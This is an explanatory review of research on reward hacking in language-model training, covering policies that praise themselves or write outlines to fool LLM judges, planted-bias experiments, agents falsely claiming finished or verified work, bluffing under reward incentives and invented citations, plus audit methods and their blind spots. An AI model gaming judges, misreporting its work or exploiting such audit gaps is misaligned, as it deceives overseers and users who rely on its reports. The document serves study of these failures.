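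In another run, the teacher was told to write a complete answer using the rubric, but no longer told to maximise the score. After fine-tuning on these answers and reinforcement learning, the policy increasingly wrote instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote that one should provide a numerical example and discuss the implications for performance. It did neither, but the judge still gave the response 30 points out of 30.

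After 896 training steps, 42.6% of the responses had at least five bullet points beginning with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide". This count can include legitimate advice, because some questions call for instructions. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Like self-advocacy, an outline of this kind depends on a weakness in the judge, which scores a description of the content as if it were the content. It isn't self-advocacy, though, because it doesn't claim that the work is done. The two runs suggest that the fine-tuning answers influence which shortcut a policy develops, while the judge determines whether any shortcut raises the score. There was only one run for each instruction, so the difference between the shortcuts could also be due to chance.

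It is less clear why distillation avoided the problem. Wang, Shi and colleagues propose that claims transfer less easily when the policy never has to reproduce a complete answer by the teacher. This is plausible, but a teacher inclined to add such claims would also give them some probability when it evaluates the policy's own text, so distillation could pass them on too. The distilled policy trained for 600 steps against the same judge and rarely produced the flagged phrases, so a judge that rewards claims is evidently not enough to make them common within that time.

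The cleanest test would use a policy that went straight into reinforcement learning. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained such policies, which scored 0.620 and 0.651 under GPT-4o-mini on the science questions, but they don't report in the text how often those policies praised themselves. So this study can't show whether self-praise would have arisen without the teacher's answers.

### Self-praise in other training runs

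*Writing-Zero* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train policies on creative writing, and measured how much of each response consisted of "redundant explanations", which it describes as unnecessary self-justification or praise appended to the piece. Judging by their names, the policies started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model that has only learned to continue text and has had no fine-tuning on example answers.

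| Training | Average response length | Average length of redundant explanation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model that returns only a number | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning with a generative reward model | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |

Self-justification became common in the run with the number-only reward model, apparently without being introduced by teacher answers. The fine-tuned model, which had no reinforcement learning, also added such explanations, but they were less than a third as long. The two reinforcement-learning runs used different algorithms as well as different reward models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. The measure is also broader than self-advocacy, because it includes unnecessary explanations of a story even when they don't praise it.

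Huang and colleagues encountered self-praise while training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, on writing and conversation. They used several stages of reinforcement learning and saw reward hacking mainly in the early stages, which covered only a few abilities. They found two recurring patterns among the responses with unusually high rewards. The model opened some responses by praising the user's question. In others it praised the response itself, for example by calling it well structured and comprehensive, adding a note about its objectivity and accuracy, or describing its tone under a bold label. In later stages, they gave any such response a score of zero.

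This report is independent of *OPD Before RL* and concerns a different kind of task. However, it gives no rate, and a search that starts from the highest-scoring responses can't show how common a pattern was overall. Training may also have strengthened an existing tendency, since chat models often praise a user's question and may sometimes praise their own answers.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a third account. It reports that He and colleagues, in work on following detailed instructions, observed models writing long self-evaluations that misled the judge checking the rubric. Yun He and Richard Yuanzhe Pang worked on both the instruction-following project and *OPD Before RL*, so the two reports are not fully independent.

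Policies had learned to mislead human graders before language models did much of the grading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards meant to imitate human judgments. People then approved the models' answers more often, although correctness barely improved. In one setting with questions about long passages, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, partly because the model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

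### Policies that exploit a judge in other ways

Training can also produce shortcuts other than self-advocacy. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a policy that misled its judge mainly through formatting. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, learned to answer short factual questions while GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. On 150 questions from a test not used in training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the policy's responses as correct, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. The judge made this mistake consistently, giving almost the same result in five repeated gradings of the same responses.

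The responses had headings, bullet points and bold text. On the training task, 55% also had invented sections titled "Key context". Su doesn't mention any claims that the answer was correct or had been checked. Su tested the effect of presentation by having GPT-4o reformat other policies' responses without changing their answers. This raised their scores by 7 to 13 percentage points. The test doesn't separately measure the effect of invented context, which is closer to fabricated evidence than to formatting.

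The exploit appeared in only one of 16 runs, which paired each of four models with each of four reward mixtures. The published reports of self-praise may likewise come from runs in which something went visibly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often training produces it.

The keyword-repeating response that Shan and Shao describe is only an illustration, in an account of such exploits that they call a synthesis of the literature. The measured cases they cite involve responses with at least some relevant content. They come from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which sorted wrongly credited criteria by the judge's mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit when the response met only part of a requirement. In 34.6%, it credited something that the response only implied, and in 29.4%, it accepted a related but different point. A false claim of completeness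 could lead to any of these mistakes, but the categories don't record whether the response made one.

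## What decides when the habit appears and how fast it spreads?

When a policy learns self-advocacy from an unaltered judge, researchers usually notice only once the habit is common. It is hard to tell when or why the policy began to exploit a particular bias, because an ordinary judge has many biases of unknown size. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), in which they planted a bias of known size in a judge and trained policies against that judge. Self-praise took more than 450 training steps to appear, compared with only 68 for another habit, but it then spread quickly. The resulting policies did worse on the tasks they had trained for than policies trained with any other planted bias.

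### A judge with a planted bias

In ordinary training, only the judge's total score is visible, not the true quality, bias and noise that make it up. CHERRL builds the reward from two parts that the experimenter can record separately:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

One judge grades the response against the rubric as usual, which gives J_clean. A second judge looks for a single feature, such as self-praise, and b is 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if not. The constant α sets the size of the bonus and is 0.5 in the main runs. Clean scores lie between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, a self-praising response with a clean score of 0.40 receives 0.90 and beats a response without self-praise that scores 0.80.

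CHERRL's bonus is about fifty times as large as the effect in Hwang and colleagues' test, where a sentence about an expert's approval raised scores by about 1% of the scale on average. The CHERRL experiment can therefore show how a policy exploits a bias towards self-praise, but not how large that bias is in ordinary judges.

The policy is Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges are Qwen3.5-27B. The prompts come from VerInstruct, a set of instructions with verifiable constraints, and HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. Each run had one of four planted biases:

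- Self-praise, such as a closing note that the response meets every requirement.
- Favoured words: "empower" and its relatives on VerInstruct, and an invitation to "feel free" to ask more on HealthBench.
- A polite or reassuring tone at the end.
- A format with three explicit parts.

The clean score only estimates true quality, because it comes from a language model with its own biases. Two of the authors graded responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. That is reasonably close, but an average over all kinds of responses could hide an error confined to self-praising ones.

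### How the study dates the onset

Wang, Hao and colleagues track two signals. The first is the average gap between the biased and clean scores at each step. The gap for a single response is α times b, so with α at 0.5 the average gap equals half the share of responses in which the second judge detects self-praise. The second is the share of top-scoring responses (those with a biased score of at least 0.99) that contain self-praise, which they measure by matching typical phrases.

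They smooth both signals over five steps and define the onset as the first step at which both have passed their thresholds. They try three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gives twelve candidate onsets. They use the most frequent candidate as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest as the ends of its range.

A gap of 0.08 means that 16% of responses earn the bonus, and a gap of 0.12 means 24%, so the onset is roughly when a fifth of responses have the habit. Neither signal measures whether quality has fallen, but the training curves show that in the runs with an onset, the biased score kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell.

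The bonus also makes self-praise over-represented among top-scoring responses. A response that praises itself can enter this group with a clean score of 0.49, compared with 0.99 for a plain response.

### Self-praise came late on both tasks

| Task | Planted bias | Onset (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
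| VerInstruct | Favoured words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | None | – |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Favoured words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Three-part format | None | – |

The two runs without an onset show that a policy may not find even a bonus of half the scale. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the behaviours were too rare in those tasks. For example, a polite closing seldom belongs in an answer to a VerInstruct prompt.

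The ranges in the table reflect only the choice of thresholds and leave out variation between repeated runs, which can be considerable. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks in which the policy could cheat. For each of eight training recipes, they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others, and were off by 24% on average. Cheating on code differs from flattering a judge, but variation on this scale would make the 18-step gap between the two self-praise onsets meaningless. The fourfold difference between self-praise and favoured words on VerInstruct is much harder to attribute to chance.

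### Does self-praise come late because it accompanies bad answers?

Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the delay by how seldom a habit accompanies good answers early in training. They measure this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps,

$$\text{OR} = \frac{s/(1-s)}{u/(1-u)}$$

where s is the share of successful responses that have the habit, and u is the share of unsuccessful ones that have it. A response counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. An odds ratio of 1 means that the habit is equally common in both groups. With the 0.53 measured for self-praise on VerInstruct, if 10% of the unsuccessful responses praised themselves, about 5.6% of the successful ones would.

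On their account, a policy readily finds a habit that is already more common in good answers. A habit more common in bad answers takes more steps to find, because the policy has to move away from responses that the clean score rewards. The order in which the habits appeared fits this explanation within each task. It fits less well across tasks, because favoured words on VerInstruct had the highest odds ratio but appeared later than two of the HealthBench habits.

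The size of the bonus makes this explanation doubtful, however. If half of the responses without self-praise succeed, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 35% of the self-praising ones do. Even if every success were worth a full point more than a failure, self-praising responses would lose about 0.15 points on average but gain 0.5 from the bonus, so self-praise would have brought a net gain from the start.

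Runs with a different α raise another difficulty. Wang, Hao and colleagues varied it for two of the biases, though not for self-praise.

| Planted bias | α | Onset | Odds ratio | Step at which the habit reached 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured words, HealthBench | 0.3 | 133 | 0.79 | 139 |
| Favoured words, HealthBench | 0.5 | 91 | 0.91 | 93 |
| Favoured words, HealthBench | 1.0 | 70 | 0.87 | 80 |
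| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 171 |
| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 171 |
| Three-part format, VerInstruct | 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 169 |

At strengths 0.3 and 1.0, the format had the higher odds ratio but set in more than 180 steps later. Odds ratios from the first 30 steps predict the wrong order at all three strengths. The tasks differ, so this doesn't refute the account, but something other than the odds ratio must strongly influence timing.

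### Does it come late because it is rare?

An odds ratio does not measure how common a habit is. It can be the same for a policy that praises itself in one response in ten and one that does so in one in ten thousand, but the second policy gives the algorithm far fewer chances to reinforce the habit.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the role of frequency directly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with unaltered judges that compared each answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept a response that contains no answer, for instance a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct. For each of 14 such patterns, they calculated the exposure before reinforcement learning began:

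$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of responses per training step (256), p is the share of the policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. The product of all three is the expected number of undeserved rewards for the pattern per step.

In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy came to exploit a pattern. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs. It was also the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

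In six further runs, two patterns competed, and in two of those runs both patterns were claims of correctness. The judge accepted one claim in 61% of cases and the other in 90%, but the policy produced the less convincing claim several times as often and exploited it first. In one run, the more convincing claim later replaced it. How often a policy produces a claim therefore helps determine whether the policy discovers it, though the judge's preferences can determine which claim the policy keeps.

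In CHERRL, the second judge is meant to reward the planted feature whenever it appears, so acceptance should be high for every bias. If exposure also determines the timing there, self-praise came late mainly because Qwen3-4B rarely praised itself at the start. That would also explain the two runs without an onset. Counting self-praise in the untrained policy's responses would test this.

Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model showed any of the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues added them to the answers used for fine-tuning. In one matched comparison, all three runs that started from a policy fine-tuned this way led to exploitation, while the three that started from a policy without the added patterns did not within 300 steps. This supports the suspicion that fine-tuning answers helped introduce the claims of compliance that Wang, Shi and colleagues observed.

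The parallel is imperfect because Lyu and colleagues count a response only if the claim replaces an answer. They don't count a full solution that ends with "I have verified this", and such sentences may be much more common in an ordinary policy.

How often the habit appears at the start of training doesn't by itself determine when it becomes common. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. Most responses in a group fail on those problems, so one that the judge wrongly accepts gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem. In Deng and colleagues' coding runs, a policy that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of its responses cheated. Sampling more responses per prompt and ordering the prompts from easy to hard each made policies reach that point sooner.

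### Why it spreads quickly once it appears

A policy that rarely praises itself unprompted may still be able to do so when asked. Wang, Hao and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each planted feature, 300 times per bias, and had the second judge check the results. The policy succeeded in 95% of attempts at self-praise, 100% for favoured words and 98.7% for tone, but only 66% for the three-part format.

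How fast the habit spreads after onset follows the same division. Over the next 100 steps, the habit became at least 40% more frequent in every run except the one with the format. The researchers' explanation is that a policy can quickly amplify what it can already write, but has to learn a rigid structure. This is plausible, but the evidence for slow spread comes from only one bias in one task.

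The runs with different bonuses support the same conclusion. With a larger bonus, favoured words reached 20% at step 80 instead of step 139. But more than tripling the bonus barely changed how fast the format spread. It reached 20% at about step 170 and 30% at about step 311 at every strength. The format's reported onset did move earlier, from step 316 to step 262, but this may be due to how the study measures onset. A gap of 0.10 requires a third of responses to have the habit when α is 0.3, but only a tenth when α is 1.0. If the gap thresholds stayed the same, a larger bonus would give an earlier onset even for a habit that spread at the same pace.

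Self-praise is as easy to write as the favoured words, so a larger bonus would probably make it spread faster too. Nobody has yet published a test of this, and a test with a much smaller bonus, close in size to the biases of real judges, would be more useful.

With unaltered judges, the quality of the judge seems to affect the final level of hacking more clearly than when hacking starts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compared 12 pairings of judge and policy. Final levels of hacking were lower with judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The onset of hacking showed no clear relation to the gap in capability between judge and policy (correlation 0.15, interval −0.52 to 0.72).

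### What the habit cost the policy

Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested the trained policies on separate benchmarks. IFBench measures how precisely a model follows instructions, and Arena-Hard consists of difficult user requests.

| Training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | Arena-Hard, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench | Arena-Hard, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-4B) | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
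| No planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Favoured words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Three-part format | 27.3 | 7.0 | – | – |
| Tone | – | – | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

The policies trained with a bias towards self-praise scored 9.6 points lower on IFBench and 11.3 points lower on HealthBench than those from clean training. Both ended up worse than the model they started from. On HealthBench, the policies trained with a bias towards certain words or tone still improved slightly on the original model, so a planted bias doesn't always undo the benefit of training.

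It's unclear why a few sentences of praise do so much harm. While the habit is spreading, the bonus accounts for much of the difference between responses in a group, so differences in quality have less influence on the update. That would slow learning but wouldn't by itself push a policy below its starting point. On VerInstruct, a closing note may also break a constraint, such as one on length or on how the response must end, but the medical questions have fewer such constraints and the loss there was just as large.

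The policy trained on VerInstruct shows no such loss on Arena-Hard, where it scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 after clean training. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the habits mislead the model that grades this benchmark. But the score of the self-praising policy trained on HealthBench fell from 10.6 to 8.5. Clean training on VerInstruct also lowered the score by 1.8 points, so differences of about two points may not mean much here.

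### Dating the onset from the training log

Outside an experiment like this one, developers have no separate clean score to compare with the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore built an agent that works from the training log alone. It receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the two parts of the score. It compares early and late responses, hypothesizes what has changed, measures how common the change is at various steps, and narrows down when it arose.

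With Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, the agent placed the onset of self-praise at step 482 on VerInstruct and step 454 on HealthBench, compared with reference steps of 478 and 460. Its errors across all six runs with an onset totaled 120 steps, 82 of them from the gradual spread of the format. The same model in a general-purpose coding agent had a total error of 198 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 fixed steps, placed the VerInstruct onset 146 steps too early and missed self-praise on HealthBench.

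The agent sometimes dated a habit accurately but misidentified it. A version with a different Qwen model dated self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but labelled it a formatting template. It also labelled the favoured words on the same task as self-praise. A developer who relied on these labels could correct the wrong bias.

The agent also had the complete log after training had finished, so it could compare the suspicious period with later steps, where the habit was obvious. A monitor running during training would not have those later steps. All six logs contained reward hacking, so the test did not measure how often the agent would raise false alarms on healthy runs.

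## Do trained models claim checks and sources that do not exist?

Unlike self-praise, which is an opinion, a statement such as "I ran the tests" is a factual claim that can be false. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce described a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, that claimed to have run code it could not run. Researchers have since counted false reports of work in newer models. On the same 97 professional tasks, one model falsely claimed success in 55 runs and another in 4.

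It is much easier to show that trained models claim nonexistent checks and sources than to show why. Experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to make false claims when it rewards claims without verifying them. However, released models have gone through several kinds of training, more than one of which can produce the same false claim.

### Comparing an agent's report with its log

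An agent that works on a computer leaves a log of its commands and their output, so researchers can compare its final report with what happened. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues did this in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) for runs on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks from fields such as medicine and finance. Scripts grade each task against an expert's reference answer, which the agent never sees. Five models attempted 108 tasks once each, and the researchers later added three newer models. They could rerun the grading scripts for 97 of the tasks.

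A claim of completion counts as false if the agent's last message claims success but rerunning the grading script on its saved files confirms that the work failed. Using only the recorded score would have blamed the agent for any mistake in the original grading. GPT-5.5 then votes three times on each case, and the majority decides whether to keep it. GPT-5.5 also marks whether the false claim involves a concrete defect, such as a missing file.

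A second check looks for answers that the agent never visibly worked out. It has four steps:

1. The reference answer shows which values in the agent's output count as the answer.
2. A program searches for each of these values in the output of commands the agent ran, in the prompt and the files it read, and in text it typed itself.
3. A value that appears in command output counts as computed. One that the agent typed by hand, with no source elsewhere in the run, is suspect, and so is one it copied from the prompt when the task required a calculation.
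4. Unclear cases go to GPT-5.5, which considers whether the task called for a calculation at all. A conviction needs two of three votes.

| Model | Runs with an answer lacking traceable work (of 97) | Runs with a false claim of completion (of 97) | False claims with a concrete defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 17 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
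| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 55 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25 | 27 | 26 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 38 | 35 | 31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 42 | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 40 | 38 |

Opus 5 and Sonnet 4.6 gave answers without traceable work in roughly one run in eight, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in half of its runs. Gemini's figure is probably too low, because 28 of its runs produced nothing to trace. Sediqin and colleagues checked every verdict against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol by hand and confirmed them all. In one Sonnet run, the agent wrote that it couldn't run the required engine and had built the results by hand to resemble the engine's output.

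They also tested the method by inserting the reference value into runs it had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs in which the value had no source in the log, but only 2 of 45 in which executed code wrote the value into the output. The agent had not legitimately obtained the value in either test, so the second result shows a blind spot in the method and doesn't measure false alarms. The method will usually miss an invented number that an agent puts into a short script and prints.

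"Fabricated", the paper's word for most of these values, may also be too strong. The values match the reference answer, and an invented number seldom does that by luck. In some runs, the model probably recalled the answer, guessed it from a few options or worked it out internally. Sediqin and colleagues say that a conviction means there was no traceable computation, and that it doesn't show an intent to cheat.

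Untraced answers and false claims of success don't always occur together, so a developer who measured only one would learn little about the other. Sonnet 4.6 usually did traceable work but falsely claimed success more often than any other model. Grok 4.7 gave untraced answers in 42 runs but made false claims in only 13.

A false claim of completion may also be an honest mistake. The agent can't see the reference, so it may run its own sensible check, pass it and report success on work that is wrong. This could explain many of the cases with a concrete defect, but it explains the other 29 claims by Sonnet 4.6 less well. In a typical one, the agent reported that all checks had passed although its own numbers were below the required level.

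Sediqin and colleagues repeated the audit on Terminal-Bench, where tests grade the final state of a computer after the agent has worked in its command line. Only 4.5% to 12.1% of tasks had an answer without traceable work, partly because most of the output is code and contains few values to trace. GPT-6.1 Sol made fewer false claims than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the intervals around their rates did not overlap. The runs came from public leaderboard entries with different set-ups, which may explain part of the difference.

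### Figures from developers' own tests

Developers publish some tests of this kind in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a reading of the card by the consultancy Digital Applied, 4.6% of the model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

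Sonnet 4.6 also made the most false claims in the independent audit, and both newer Claude models tested there made few. The two tests measure different things, so the similarity of their percentages means little, but both show that the problem was severe in Sonnet 4.6 and much rarer in its successors.

The behavior had not disappeared, however. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on the card for another Anthropic model, lists failures that include a fabricated verification and a false claim to be looking after pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). These are single cases, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

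General tests of honesty can miss the problem. MASK measures whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes to be false. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an honesty rate of 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6 on this test, but the same model falsely claimed completion in 57% of the audited runs. The model may not have believed those claims were false when it made them, or the pressure in MASK may not resemble conditions at the end of a long task.

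### When the reward pays for a bluff

To show that a reward causes false claims, an experimenter has to change only the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) did this in *Honesty Is a Race*, in a setting where only one of two answers can be checked. Their reward uses fixed rules instead of a judge.

In one version, a model reads a short program and says whether it is correct. For example, the program might return 7 for the fifth term of the sequence that starts at 1 and rises by 2, when the right answer is 9. The model can answer "buggy" and give this input as a counterexample, which an automatic checker confirms by running the code. Or it can answer "correct", which no finite set of tests can fully confirm. The model receives a reward of b for answering "correct", whether or not the program is correct. It receives a larger reward, r, for answering "buggy" with a valid counterexample, and nothing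 if the counterexample fails.

On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. The honest attempt earns r only when the model finds a valid counterexample, which happens with probability p. The attempt therefore earns more on average when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that honesty would persist through training above this threshold and collapse below it. They measured p before reinforcement learning began, so they did not need to fit the prediction to the results.

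Their main experiments use logic puzzles and a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. The model must say whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. They deliberately give it a reward of b for answering "it follows" without a proof, so that this answer stands in for "correct". It gets a reward of r for answering "it does not follow" if it also gives a valid list of everything that does follow.

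In one comparison, r was 1.39 times b. The original model produced a valid list in 66% of its attempts. Another version, first trained with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists, did so in 77%. The figures below use b = 1. Those in the third and fourth rows are for a hypothetical group of eight responses to one puzzle, two of them bluffs, with the group's average reward subtracted from each reward.

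| | Original model | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for an honest attempt | 0.66 × 1.39 = 0.92 | 0.77 × 1.39 = 1.07 |
| Reward for a bluff | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average advantage of a bluff | +0.062 | −0.053 |
| Average advantage of an honest attempt | −0.021 | +0.018 |
| Honest answers after 160 steps (three runs each) | 20–47% | 78–82% |

Both versions were more than 94% honest at the start. An 11-point difference in skill was enough to put them on opposite sides of the threshold, and training then widened the gap. The extra training had also made the second version more settled on the puzzles where "it follows" is true, so skill may not explain the whole gap.

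Across seven combinations of model and task, no run above the threshold ended in collapse, which the study defines as at most 20% honest answers. They included two code models and a mathematics test that guaranteed a reward for answering "I don't know". Some runs slightly below the threshold also avoided collapse. This is the race in the study's title. Bluffs crowd out honest attempts, but the remaining attempts improve with practice, and honesty recovers if p rises fast enough.

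A control experiment supports this explanation. Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a random reward for honest verdicts, given with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both rewards had the same average at the start, but the random one did not increase when the model's attempts improved. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with a real check stayed honest, while all nine with the random reward collapsed.

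The simple threshold leaves out the programs that really are correct. On these, training rightly reinforces the answer "correct", and the effect spills over to buggy programs because both use the same word. To a first approximation, a training step increases honesty on buggy programs only if

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where p̃ is the success rate weighted towards items on which the model still gives both answers, and κ is the strength of the spillover. The spillover fades as the model settles on the correct programs, so runs just above the threshold first become less honest and then recover.

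The same spillover limits how much a larger r can help. When pr/b was 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74%. The reward for finding bugs was too large, so the models had learned to report bugs that weren't there.

The collapsed models' internal activations still distinguished the two kinds of logic puzzle. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations before reinforcement learning. In ten models that had collapsed, the same classifier still ranked the two kinds correctly in 92% to 99% of random pairs. The paper calls the behaviour bluffing because the models no longer reported a distinction they still represented.

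A judge that sees only the final response can create a similar incentive if it gives credit for "I recalculated the dose and it holds" whether or not the calculation took place. A policy that recalculates will sometimes find an error and have to report it or do more work, while one that only writes the sentence gets the credit every time. The same threshold wouldn't apply, because a judge's credit is less certain than a fixed b. The experiments also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. For one of the logic models, restoring it would lower the threshold to r = b, so any r larger than b would favour honest attempts.

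### Do invented references come from reward?

References are another way to study false claims, because a source either exists or doesn't. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered his predictions and analysis methods before querying any model, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

Naboulsi wrote 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third about real but rarely cited ones, and a third about works that don't exist. A model can't easily recall an obscure work or an imaginary one, so if lack of knowledge were the only cause of invention, the model should behave similarly on both. He reasoned that if reward were a cause, invention would rise especially steeply on the obscure works.

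The models came from three open families: Tülu 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family had four versions, saved at successive stages of training:

- a base model, before any fine-tuning;
- a version fine-tuned on example answers;
- a version further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers;
- the final release, which for Tülu 3 followed reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

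Each of the twelve models answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two academic citations, and one allowed the model to admit uncertainty. The fourth asked for an answer of the same length as the one with citations but didn't mention sources, which separates the effect of requesting citations from that of requesting more text. Programs looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search rechecked any that the programs couldn't confirm. A response counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation.

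On the obscure works, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after the final stage of training. The registered prediction that this rise would be steeper than on well-known works failed, because the difference was not significant. It failed again when Naboulsi added three more models, and the estimated rise was then slightly steeper on the well-known works.

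Asking for citations raised the share from 34.2% to 73.7% in models trained beyond the base stage, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. When the prompt asked for a long answer without sources, the share in the trained models was 45.5%, so length explains only part of the increase.

The low figures for the base models don't show that they cite sources accurately. OLMo 2's base version gave a citation in only 5.3% of its responses, compared with 76% for the final version, and a response without citations can't contain a fake one. One of the added base models, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a trained model, with fabrication rising from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why, but perhaps its original training text already included many examples of questions with sourced answers.

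The exact levels are uncertain too. Naboulsi labelled a sample of 150 citations himself and found that 78% of those the procedure called fabricated were in fact fabricated. The searching model also began to call citations fabricated more readily partway through the study. This shift didn't differ between training stages, so it is unlikely to explain the rise from base to final models.

The timing of the rise is the most important evidence on whether reward caused it. The odds of a fabricated citation were 10 times those of the base models after fine-tuning on example answers, and 17 times after each of the two later stages. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of the increase was present before any preference training or reinforcement learning. It is unclear how much the later stages added, because the intervals are wide: 5 to 18 for fine-tuning and 9 to 31 for the later stages.

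Naboulsi also tested whether a grader that could not check if sources existed would favour the trained models. He built a simple preference model that received only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. It scored the final OLMo 2 model's response higher than the base model's in 85.8% of pairs, but in only 51.6% when both responses had the same number of citations. A reward based on such features would encourage models to cite more, and models that cite more from memory also invent more. However, this grader was built for the study and was not used to train any of the models.

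He answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". A model that has learned to follow instructions will supply references when asked. If it cannot reproduce a suitable real source, it may invent one, even if training never rewarded invention.

### Telling the possible causes apart

A model can learn to claim that it checked something from human text alone. People write "I tested this" in forum posts and notes on code, usually because they did. A model that learns to continue such text can write the same sentence without having tested anything. Fine-tuning on example answers strengthens the pattern if those answers report checks the model cannot run or cite sources it cannot consult.

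Testing the same model before and after each stage of training helps show whether a habit came from imitation or reward. A habit already common after fine-tuning can't have come from that model's own reinforcement learning. In Naboulsi's data, most of the rise appears by the end of fine-tuning. But if a stronger model wrote the example answers, that model may have learned from a judge. Imitation can then pass on a habit that the judge rewarded in the stronger model. In the experiments by Wang, Shi and colleagues, the teacher's answers may similarly have passed on claims of rubric compliance.

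Ordinary error is another possible explanation, particularly in long tasks. An agent can lose track of which tests it ran, misread their output or trust a check that was too weak. Such mistakes should sometimes lead it to report failure on work that succeeded, whereas a reward for claims of success would produce mostly false claims of success. Sediqin and colleagues count false claims of success but not false reports of failure, so their figures can't show whether one is more common than the other. They could easily count the false reports of failure from the same logs, but an imbalance alone wouldn't prove that reward was responsible, because human reports of finished work also tend to be positive.

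Evidence from inside the model is less decisive. Naboulsi trained a classifier on the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, and it separated invented from real citations well, with a score of 0.886 where 0.5 is chance. This shows that the activations carry information about which citations are fake, but not that the model knows they are fake or which stage of training led it to write them. The classifier in *Honesty Is a Race* is more informative because the researchers fitted it before reinforcement learning and could watch the model's answers change while the distinction remained.

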